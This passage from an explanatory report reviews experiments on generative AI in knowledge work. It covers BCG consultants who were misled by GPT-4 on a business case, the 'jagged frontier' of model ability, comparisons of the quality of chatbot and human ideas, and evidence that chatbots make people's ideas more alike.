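GPT-4 improved the notes but not their recommendations. BCG consultants and business school students, who did not know the right answer, rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was. GPT-4 raised these ratings by 1.0 point, and by 1.5 with the overview. Notes that recommended the wrong brand averaged 5.3 without a chatbot, and GPT-4 added 1.4 to 1.8 points, bringing them to about 7. Correct notes written without a chatbot averaged just under 6. A manager who judged the notes by the quality of their arguments would therefore tend to prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without it. The estimated gain for wrong notes is imprecise, because only about 20 consultants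 in the control group chose the wrong brand.

### How many consultants followed GPT-4

The fall in correct answers gives a rough idea of how common over-reliance was. Suppose that a share *r* of the consultants took GPT-4's recommendation as it stood, and that the others did as well as the control group. If GPT-4 is right with probability *m*, and a consultant working alone is right with probability *h*, then

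share of correct answers = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, so *m* is close to 0. With *h* at 0.84, the 71% rate of correct answers in the GPT-4 group implies that about 16% of consultants followed the model, and the 60% rate in the overview group implies that about 29% did. If GPT-4 was sometimes right, more consultants must have followed it to cause the same fall in correct answers.

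Many consultants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. BCG points out that the model produced these reasons after its recommendation, so they were not the basis for it. Some of the same researchers have since analysed how the consultants questioned the model.

Experience and ability gave consultants only limited protection against being misled. Averaged over all three groups, consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right than those who had been there longer. GPT-4 reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount among consultants who had no training in using it. According to BCG, even the consultants who had done best on the first task performed 17% worse with GPT-4.

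### Why the overview may have hurt

Before working on the business case, consultants who received the overview saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were told not to rely on it heavily for such problems. Yet they did worse, by 11 percentage points, than colleagues who had GPT-4 without any warning. This difference is not firmly established, since one at least as large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect.

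BCG suspects that training made the consultants too confident in their ability to use GPT-4. Nobody measured their confidence, so this is a guess, but it fits the time they spent. The trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained consultants who also used GPT-4, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

A simpler possibility is that the overview taught people to write better prompts for GPT-4, which tend to produce a fuller and more polished note. That was an advantage with the shoe, but with Kleding it may have left the reader with fewer doubts about an argument for the wrong brand. The trained group's notes did score somewhat higher for coherence, but that difference could also be chance. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people only the prompting advice, some only the warning, and some both.

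The result is weak evidence against training in general, because the instruction lasted half an hour and came immediately before the task. On the shoe task, the same kind of overview helped a little.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it gets wrong. GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that consultants would consider about as hard, whereas a person would succeed at tasks up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it. GPT-4 could generate ideas easily, for instance, while some language models of the time struggled with basic arithmetic.

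The researchers give three reasons why workers cannot see this boundary in advance. Language models have abilities that their developers did not deliberately build in, and these grow quickly. The models are useful for specialised work straight away, without being adapted to it. And they make plausible mistakes, while developers offer little guidance on where to expect them. People learn by trial and error, which works poorly if they don't notice the errors.

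Where a task has a right answer, under the formula above, a user who sometimes takes the model's answer unchecked gains if the model is right more often than the user alone (*m* greater than *h*), and loses if it is right less often. The boundary therefore depends on the user. A model that is right 60% of the time would help a novice who is right 40% of the time and harm BCG's consultants, who were right 84% of the time.

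Both of BCG's results fit Dang and Nguyen's idea of a judgement burden. The consultants had to judge GPT-4's output themselves on both tasks, but accepting it unchecked hurt their performance only on the business case.

### Objections to the experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised both tasks several times until one lay on each side of the boundary, rather than sampling ordinary consulting work. The 19-point fall therefore doesn't measure GPT-4's average effect on business analysis, or how often consultants meet tasks beyond the boundary. Their preregistered plan did not mention a jagged frontier, so the concept is their interpretation of the results.

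The researchers could make sure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, but not that consultants would believe it, so the result is not circular. Most consultants could solve the case on their own, had time to do so and would have benefited from getting it right.

The claim that the two tasks seemed equally hard has less support. It rests on the judgement of the researchers and the BCG professionals who helped them write the tasks. No participant did both tasks, so none could compare them.

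The tasks also differed in several ways. The shoe questions had no single right answer, and a plain prompt was enough to get a good response. The business case had one right answer, and finding it meant trusting the interviews over the numbers. The study included only one task outside the frontier, a limitation Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which of these differences mattered most.

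The coherence ratings suggest that GPT-4 can help with one part of an assignment and hurt another. On the same case, and often in the same note, it improved the argument but made the recommendation worse. A consultant could have worked out the answer alone and then used GPT-4 to write it up, but nobody tested this.

### Other workplaces

Later trials have also found that chatbots help with some tasks and hurt with others, even when no task was designed to make the model fail. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, a randomised trial from 2025, workers with a chatbot scored 17% higher and were 34% faster when extracting information from complex documents, but scored 12% lower when analysing data.

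Klier and colleagues (2026) tested 128 workers at an industrial firm. With a chatbot, the workers were faster on all three tasks, and the quality of their work rose on two but fell on the third, finding information. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes what is almost certainly the same study, part of a project Klier ran with the machinery maker Liebherr from 2024 to July 2025. The other two tasks were summarising content and developing new ideas. As at BCG, employees who started from a lower level benefited most.

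The two trials show that the name of a task reveals little about whether a chatbot will help with it. With a chatbot, workers did better at getting information in the public sector but worse at the industrial firm. One plausible reason is that the public sector workers had the documents in front of them, whereas someone doing research has to find reliable sources first. But BCG's consultants also had all the documents they needed, and GPT-4 still led many of them to the wrong brand. A model may find a fact that a document states plainly but miss a remark that should change how a table is read.

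In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that chatbots typically speed up work, but whether they improve its quality depends on the task. BCG's consultants saved time on both tasks, so a manager who measured only speed would have counted both as successes.

### Combining people and machines before GPT-4

The consulting results also fit older research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses on decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better on content-creation tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say their own findings fit this pattern, since the consultants were creating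 content when they invented a shoe and making a decision when they chose a brand.

The formula for correct answers shows why a person and a machine together are so often less accurate than the better of the two alone. When people choose between the machine's answer and their own without knowing which is more likely to be right in a given case, their accuracy lies between the machine's (*m*) and their own (*h*). Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and the person follows the machine in half of all cases. Together they are right 85% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine. To beat both, the person has to recognise the cases in which the machine is wrong.

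This seems to be easier for people who know more than the machine. In the meta-analysis, combining people with AI improved performance on average when people alone were better than the AI alone. BCG's consultants were an exception, because they were better than GPT-4 at the Kleding case but did worse when they used it. Perhaps this happened because a chatbot gives reasons for a wrong answer in fluent prose, whereas many earlier systems gave only a prediction or a score.

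Nearly all of these experiments took place before GPT-4 existed, so the averages describe earlier tools. The distinction between creating and deciding is also rough, because product innovation involves choosing among ideas as well as coming up with them. The consultants who invented shoes were graded on how well they explained their choice of the best idea, but nobody checked whether they had chosen well.

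### What newer models change

The 2026 journal article adds new graders to the 2023 experiment but does not test a newer model. Models available in late 2026 are far better at analysing several sources step by step, and one of them might well solve the Kleding case at the first attempt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect this, writing that "any given task may move inside with the release of a new model".

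If that happened, relying on the chatbot would start to help. Suppose a new model were right about Kleding 95% of the time and 29% of consultants took its answer unchecked, as in the overview group. By the formula, 87% of consultants would be right, compared with 84% without a chatbot. In 2023, the same habit lowered the share who were right by 24 percentage points.

But progress may leave the boundary uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argued in 2025 that models improve fastest on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it for correct answers. A program can easily check a proof or code, but there is no quick test of whether a company invested in the right brand. If Karpathy is right, models would improve more slowly at strategic decisions like the Kleding one than at mathematics or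 programming, and people would find it even harder to guess from a model's successes where it will fail.

A firm can estimate *m* and *h* for a given kind of case by testing each new model on the firm's past work. It could take 50 old cases whose outcomes are known, give the model the documents that staff had at the time, and compare how often the model and the staff were right. This works as long as the outcomes were not in the model's training data. If the model was right in 30 of the 50 cases and the staff in 40, the firm would have reason to let people reach their own conclusion first and use the chatbot only to write it up.

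## Are ideas made with a chatbot better?

Two comparisons are easily confused. Researchers can compare a model's own ideas with people's, which shows a firm whether a prompt could replace a brainstorming session. They can also compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did when consultants invented shoes, which shows a firm whether to give chatbots to the staff who brainstorm. The answers can differ. For example, GPT-4's ideas might be better than an employee's but still not help an employee who ignores the best of them.

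### GPT-4 and a class of MBA students

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas for 50-dollar products from 50 MBA students on a product design course with 200 ideas that GPT-4 generated alone. For 100 of its ideas, GPT-4 got the same instructions as the students. For the other 100, the researchers also showed it six ideas that had scored well in earlier years of the course.

The students' ideas averaged 40.4% on the purchase intent scale. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without the examples and 49.3% with them. The six-point gap between the students and GPT-4 without examples is the fairer comparison, because both had the same instructions. All three averages are below the scale's midpoint of 50%.

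The gap was much larger among the best ideas. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and 5 from the students, so an idea from GPT-4 was seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Ideas that GPT-4 produced without the examples were six times as likely to be there (15 out of 100, against 5 out of 200). A modest difference in average purchase intent, here a few points, can make a large difference at the extremes. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with equal spread, averages one standard deviation apart are enough to produce a sevenfold difference at this cutoff.

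A firm that develops only its best few ideas would therefore have taken nearly all of them from GPT-4. Comparing equal numbers of ideas also understates the model's advantage, because a firm could get far more ideas from GPT-4 than from its staff for the same money. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that an idea usually costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time and travel.

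### Better ideas or better sales copy?

More persuasive wording probably explains less than half of GPT-4's lead of six to nine points over the students. Terwiesch and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 reword all 200 student ideas in its own style, then asked new respondents to rate both versions, with nobody seeing the same idea twice. The reworded ideas scored 0.9 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data make an effect above 2.3 points unlikely. The rewording also lengthened the average text from 63 to 82 words, apparently without making the products more attractive.

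The same test shows that such ratings are imprecise, since the scores of the original ideas and their reworded versions had a correlation of only 0.53. Some rewordings may have changed the idea itself, but much of the difference is probably due to chance in who rated which idea. Several of the 40 best-rated ideas may therefore have ranked that high by luck. Chance affects students' and GPT-4's ideas alike, so it is more likely to have hidden part of the gap between them than to have created it.

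GPT-4 might also have repeated existing products, because the training data of language models include the catalogues of online shops. Terwiesch and colleagues asked another panel how novel each idea was "relative to other products you have seen". The students' ideas averaged 40.6%, and GPT-4's averaged 36.7% without examples and 36.1% with them. The gap is statistically significant but small, and all three averages lie between "slightly" and "moderately" novel. GPT-4 was evidently not just listing familiar products, but some of its ideas could still have been copies of obscure products that the respondents had never seen.

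Neither check addresses the choice of MBA students as the comparison group. They are selected for ability, and many have practised pitching, which could be why the rewording did not help them. Terwiesch and colleagues accept that GPT-4 might still have a stylistic advantage over less practised writers. But most of the students were not professional product developers, who know what things cost to make and which similar products have failed. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 had better ideas than capable beginners. Terwiesch and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison with professionals on sustainable packaging, in which ChatGPT's ideas scored higher on novelty and customer benefit, but only one expert judged the novelty.

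### New businesses for a circular economy

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, set a broader problem. In 2023, they ran a public contest with an AI company and the website Freelancer.com for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to reuse and regenerate materials instead of throwing them away. The contest drew 125 people from around the world and produced 54 human proposals. The researchers wrote prompts for GPT-4 to generate another 180. Three hundred people recruited online then rated 13 proposals each.

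The human proposals were more novel, while GPT-4's had higher "strategic viability", which roughly means that they looked more workable as businesses. The human proposals averaged 3.51 for novelty. GPT-4's averaged 3.23 when each came from a separate session, and 3.47 when the researchers generated them one after another in a single session and told the model to make each proposal different from the earlier ones.

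Boussioux and colleagues describe the GPT-4 proposals as the work of humans and AI together, but the humans were the researchers who wrote the prompts, not the people in the contest. The experiment therefore shows what skilled prompting can get out of a model, rather than what happens when the usual contestants receive a chatbot. It resembles the comparison with the MBA students more than the one between consultants at BCG.

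### What the pooled studies found

Several meta-analyses combine experiments like these. They report Hedges' *g*, an effect in standard deviations with a small correction for studies with few participants.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Models alone were about as creative as people, while people with a model were somewhat more creative than people without one. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) pooled 17 studies comparing only models with people, and found a small advantage for the models that could be due to chance. The models' ideas at first seemed more original, but this was due to a few studies with very large effects. A third meta-analysis, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, compared only people using AI with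 people working without it, and its results are the most favourable to chatbots.

| Comparison | Source | Studies | Effect in SDs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against people | Holzner and colleagues | 21 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) |
| Model alone against people | de Rooij and Biskjaer | 17 | Small, favours models, not significant |
| People with a model against people without | Holzner and colleagues | 12 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
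| People with a model against people without | *Uneven Gains* | 44 | 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) |

Some studies appear in both of Holzner and colleagues' rows. Holzner and colleagues also found that people working with a model produced less diverse ideas, which matters to a firm that collects ideas from many people.

### Why the estimates disagree

Differences in the tasks explain much of the gap between the near-zero averages for models alone and the sevenfold advantage in the top tenth that Terwiesch and colleagues measured. More than a third of the comparisons that Holzner and colleagues pooled concern creative writing, and fewer than 15% concern ideas for businesses. Models did much worse than people at creative writing (−0.72) and much better in the alternate uses task (0.86), in which participants think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick. An average of the two is a poor guide to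 how well models invent products.

The average also depends heavily on one paper, which supplied 52 of the 100 comparisons between models and people. It tested university participants against five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Holzner and colleagues checked their result by leaving out one comparison at a time, but this doesn't show how the average would change without the whole paper. They also found signs that small studies favourable to models were missing. When they added 24 imputed results to correct for this, the estimate rose from −0.05 to 0.36. The imputed results are guesses, but the original estimate is not firm evidence that models and people are equal if a standard correction changes its direction.

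For GPT-4 alone, Holzner and colleagues estimated an advantage of 0.50 over people, whereas de Rooij and Biskjaer found no significant advantage for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The two findings are compatible, because a real advantage can fail to reach significance when the data are too few or too inconsistent. In an interview with Eric Dolan for *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* (2025), de Rooij and Biskjaer suggested that a model asked for a creative idea returns the "most likely creative idea", something that people have often called creative before. Their meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

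Another source of disagreement is the number of ideas. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. In most comparisons the models did better than the average person, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, but the advantage shrank when researchers matched the number of answers. A model that lists 40 uses for a brick may have the most original one simply because the person it is compared with lists only 5. A psychologist comparing abilities should match the numbers, but a firm may reasonably count producing 40 ideas in seconds as an advantage.

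The estimates for people with a model are closer than they look, since their intervals overlap. *Uneven Gains* found larger benefits for non-experts and general tasks than for experts and specialised ones, so a different mix of participants could account for much of the difference. The paper also warns that researchers may have published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, which would make 0.54 too high.

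Holzner and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people by background. The estimated benefit of using a model was 0.65 for laypeople and −0.02 for business professionals. The wide interval for professionals (−0.58 to 0.54) includes both a clear gain and a clear loss, so the result doesn't contradict the gains among consultants at BCG. For product ideas, the estimate was 0.74, also with a wide interval (0.13 to 1.36).

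The most surprising result is that GPT-3.5 helped people more than GPT-4 did, with estimated effects of 0.59 and 0.09. GPT-3.5 was probably not the better assistant, because the estimates also reflect differences in users and tasks. Six of the 21 comparisons come from a single paper in which laypeople used GPT-3.5 for tasks such as finding a new use for an object, while several of the GPT-4 studies involved business people or academics.

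The true effect of a chatbot on creativity seems to vary between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 around an average of 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, a chatbot would make people's work less creative in nearly one setting in three.

### What the person adds

If ideas improve when people get a chatbot, the people may still have contributed little. To find out, researchers need to add a group in which the model works alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read papers on experiments with people and AI across all kinds of work. By October 2026 it included 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

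These figures cover decisions as well as creative work, so they are not estimates for ideas alone. On creation tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI performed about equally well when each worked alone, which agrees with the pooled studies of creativity. Holzner and colleagues cite recent work that found no significant gain when people contributed to ideas a model had generated. A manager who needs a long list of ideas might therefore do about as well by asking the model directly.

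Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. But the researchers did not randomise how studies divided the work, and studies that divided it may differ in other ways. In principle, staff could supply knowledge that a model lacks, such as details of a customer's complaint or of a project that failed last year. Most of the experiments described here used problems that needed no such knowledge, so people had little chance to show what they could add.

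In science, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) also found no clear gain from working with AI. It compared research teams of people and AI with all-human teams. Human judges did not rate the AI-assisted ideas significantly higher, although revising an idea over several rounds improved its quality. An AI judge did favor the AI-assisted proposals, so in studies that save money by using a model as the judge, part of the reported advantage may come from the model's bias toward AI-assisted work.

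### Where people are still ahead

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest direct comparisons, tested about 10,000 people from several continents and various models, which gave some 200,000 responses. The task was to list ten words as different from one another as possible, and a program scored each list by the average distance in meaning between its words. According to *Beating the Bot* (HKU Bulletin, 2026), an account from the University of Hong Kong, people and models both averaged about 79 out of 100, but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' only from about 70 to 85. The account does not name the models.

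A single answer from a model is thus a safe choice on the word test, and better than many people's. But people wrote the best lists, whereas GPT-4 supplied most of the top ideas for 50-dollar products. This is probably because the tests measure different things. The words in a list only have to be unrelated, but a product also has to be useful to somebody, and respondents were no more likely to want to buy the products they found novel. The word test can't show whether people would also produce the best products.

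Asking models to be more imaginative did not close the gap. An earlier version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that scores fell when the researchers told models to answer as da Vinci, Curie or Jobs. Repeated instructions to think more creatively led the models to make up false answers.

### How old the evidence is

Most of these results come from models that firms no longer have much reason to use. Holzner and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for almost half of their comparisons. The newest models they name, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The studies that De Rooij and Biskjaer analyzed appeared between January 2022 and January 2025. The article by Terwiesch and colleagues, accepted in July 2026, compares idea quality using a March 2023 version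 of GPT-4.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared an older model, GPT-4, with 102 pairs of people recruited in December 2023. The problems were how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive employee parties, and help society save water. Trained judges rated a single answer from GPT-4 as more creative than the pairs' answers on the cafeteria and the parties, but not on saving water.

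Luan and colleagues also let two copies of GPT-4 work together. In one version, the first copy proposed a solution, the second scored it and suggested improvements, and the first revised it until it received 10 out of 10, which took about four exchanges. These answers beat the human pairs' answers on creativity in all three tasks. An experiment that asks a model for only one idea can therefore underestimate what the same model would produce with feedback and revision. The human pairs had no such scorer and were paid volunteers with no stake in the problems, so the result is weaker evidence about a company's own staff.

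Newer models do not always score higher on standard creativity tests. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) found no evidence of improvement over time among 14 models. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4-turbo scored lower on the ten-word test than the original GPT-4 and used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. Huang and colleagues describe a benchmark that tested more than 40 models on generating scientific ideas. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its score, though the judges were also models and may have been biased.

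Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, may have found part of the reason. When their test also required answers to be appropriate, advanced models gave more fitting but less novel answers than many smaller ones. They suspect that developers' training pushes models toward such answers. This would match the circular-economy contest, where GPT-4's proposals were more viable and less novel. The loss of novelty might matter little for a 50-dollar product, but it would matter more to a firm looking for something its competitors have not thought of. None of these studies compares product ideas from a 2026 model with ideas from people, so the size of the trade-off in current models is unknown.

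## Do people who use the same chatbots end up with similar ideas?

People who use the same chatbots usually end up with similar ideas. A chatbot can improve each person's idea but make the group's ideas less varied, because many people receive versions of the same good suggestion. If ten employees each propose a different product with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If a chatbot instead suggests one product with a 20% chance and all ten propose it, every employee has a better idea, but the company's chance of success falls to 20%. To beat the original 65%, the employees would need at least five different products, each with an independent 20% chance (1 − 0.8^5 = 67%).

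Ideas can also become more similar across an industry when competitors use the same models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) warns that customers could then have less choice, and cites evidence that scientists who use AI tools study a narrower range of topics.

### How researchers compute diversity

The usual measure of a set's diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues used embeddings of 512 numbers per idea, but two numbers are enough to show how the measure works. Suppose a program represents a book holder as (1, 0), a laptop riser as (0.96, 0.28) and a strap for water bottles as (0, 1). Each vector has a length of 1, so the cosine similarity of two ideas is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. That is 0.96 for the holder and the riser,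 0.28 for the riser and the strap, and 0 for the holder and the strap. The average is 0.41, so the diversity of the set is 0.59.

The average difference between pairs of ideas can hide a lot of copying. If 50 people propose one product and another 50 propose an unrelated one, about half of all pairs are identical and half have nothing in common, so diversity is about 0.5 even though there are only two ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the ideas. In this example, 98 of the 99 links have zero length, so the average length is about 0.01.

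Embedding similarity scores also depend on wording. Deng and colleagues found that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 because they were phrased differently. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a language model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. To avoid this, they had a model sort each idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, and then counted how many different combinations each set of ideas covered. People's ideas were still more varied than the language model's, but the gap was two to three times as large on one common embedding measure as on the categories.

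This is consistent with the earlier finding that most of the gap between GPT-4 and the MBA students remained after rewording. Rewording removes a uniform style, but the kettlebell and the jump rope would still have the same sensors and app. Whether they count as two ideas depends on the purpose, since a manufacturer of gym equipment may see them as separate products while an investor may see them as the same investment.

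### Short stories and toys

The early evidence comes from everyday creative tasks. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write without AI, 100 to have the option of getting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and 98 to have the option of getting up to five. Writers couldn't paste the ideas into their stories. Almost nine in ten of those offered ideas asked for at least one.

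A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. For writers offered one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored low on a test of creative thinking gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained little or nothing.

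The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points among writers who could request one idea and by 0.72 among those who could request five, so having more ideas to choose from reduced the effect only slightly. The 95 unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points from the least to the most similar. If their scores follow a bell curve, that range is about five standard deviations, so the increases are roughly half a standard deviation.

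The experiment could overstate the problem for professionals. Every click sent GPT-4 the same prompt for a given topic, so writers could not steer it towards their own interests. An engineer who describes a particular customer's complaint would get a less generic answer. But the experiment could also understate the problem, because the writers had to compose the story themselves, while many people at work hand in a chatbot's text almost unchanged.

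*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) compared the ideas from another team's experiments with one another and found much stronger convergence. In those experiments, ChatGPT users had produced more original and useful ideas than people working alone or with a search engine. The tasks included choosing gifts, repurposing household items and designing toys from everyday objects, and each participant submitted one idea.

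The most striking similarity was among ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the authors' own research institute, reports that nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

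The toy is an extreme example, but ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments. The researchers who ran the original experiments replied that they had designed the tasks to measure individual creativity in everyday life, not the variety of a group's ideas. That is a fair reason for caution in applying the results to companies, but it doesn't explain why nine people chose the same name.

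### How large the effect is

Terwiesch and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their own comparison of product ideas and in data from three other research teams. No user chose or edited the models' ideas in these comparisons. The table gives the average similarity between ideas, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

| Task | Model | People | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
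| Problems in the circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Solutions for the circular economy | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of an imaginary event | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for an object | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The models' ideas were less diverse in every row, and the result also held for two other measures of diversity. The gaps range from 0.38 SDs for unusual uses to 5.54 SDs for one set of circular-economy solutions. A gap of 5.54 SDs would be implausible for idea quality, but here the SD is only about 0.05, because each idea's score is its average similarity to all the others in the set. A gap of 0.3 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1 is therefore more than 5 SDs.

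The loss of diversity seems smaller when people use a model than when a model replaces them. A meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues put the loss at 0.86 SD. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and call the effect small. The conference version of their review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 SD. They found no sign that selective publication had produced the effect.

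Differences between the tasks explain part of the range in results. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when the task limited what people could write about, and less when almost any answer would do. The smallest gap in the table fits this pattern, because it comes from a task about unusual uses for a brick, which has many possible answers. The gap was largest in the circular-economy tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues describe these tasks as complex and open-ended, but they also limited everyone to a single theme.

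How similar chatbots' ideas appear also depends on how similarity is measured. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for objects. All three models were less diverse than people on every task. But on unusual uses, Claude's answers were 31% as diverse as people's when the researchers compared embeddings, and 72% as diverse when they checked whether two answers expressed the same use.

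### Why the ideas converge

Deng and colleagues trace much of the problem to how developers train the models. Each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows bird migration, and a programmer who dislikes exercise might suggest turning workouts into a game. A language model learns from the writing of both, but it merges their knowledge into a single set of probabilities, so it tends to return what is likely overall. Developers then train it further on pooled human ratings, which pushes it towards answers that most raters like.

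The researchers tested this by asking 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They gave every idea three of 28 categories, one each for its goal, the need and the product's form. They first compared the opening ideas, which no earlier ideas could have influenced. The opening ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered about 9. Ten sessions of GPT-5.6, which the researchers tested in August 2026, covered only 4.2, close to the minimum of 3. Ten people who each asked GPT-5.6 for a single idea would therefore have received very similar ideas.

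Terwiesch and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ideas were more alike when they came from separate sessions. The diversity of 100 ideas was 0.68 when it wrote them all in one session and 0.45 when each came from its own session. Within a conversation, a model has access to its earlier suggestions and can avoid repeating them, but it has no record of its suggestions to other people. A department in which everyone privately asks the same question will therefore probably get less varied ideas than one employee who asks for a long list.

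This problem gets worse as more people use the same model. Azad and Baten model the share of an idea's distinctiveness that a user loses as 1 − e^(−XΔ), where *X* is the number of other people using the same model for the task and Δ is how much more alike the model's ideas are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.33, so a user would lose 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. In the most favourable combination of model and task, the losses would be 12% and 73%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula treats extra similarity as the probability that two ideas clash, and two similar slogans can both work.

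Users also tend to stay close to the first ideas they see. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by people who could ask GPT-4 for help were about 5% closer to its suggestions than stories written without it. Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that a good first suggestion removes the motive to look for others, and that people who start with a vague goal receive the model's most typical answers. Her paper is theoretical and has no new data, but it explains why users rarely notice that they share ideas with other people, since they can judge whether an idea is well made but can't see who else received it.

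A model's own early ideas constrain it in a similar way. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, each additional idea added about one new category on average, out of a possible three, for both people and GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues call this fixation. If a list begins with a device that tracks progress, later ideas tend to be devices that track progress too.

People's work can become more alike even as each piece becomes more varied. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a writing experiment in which stories combined more genres when the AI did more of the creative work. The average rose from 3.45 genres without AI to 4.07 in the group that left the most to it. Across the stories as a whole, though, writers relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction.

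### When AI examples added variety

In a large brainstorming experiment from 2025, seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse rather than more similar. Participants saw a set of example ideas before writing their own. The sets contained no AI ideas, a few or many, and the human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could build on one another over time.

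One plausible explanation is that the comparison group also saw examples, all from other participants. People can get stuck on one another's ideas, and the model's suggestions may have brought in ideas from outside the group. The participants also read the AI's ideas as examples and then wrote their own, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a toy idea can submit its answer. If this is right, a firm would lose less variety by showing staff a broad selection of AI ideas than by letting each person ask a chatbot for one.

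### Ways to widen the set

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several remedies on the task of inventing products for college students. They measured the diversity of 100 ideas for each remedy and compared it with the students' score of 0.773. The last column shows how much of the original diversity gap between the students and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 each remedy closed.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity | Share of gap closed |
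|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 | |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 | 95% |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 | 91% |
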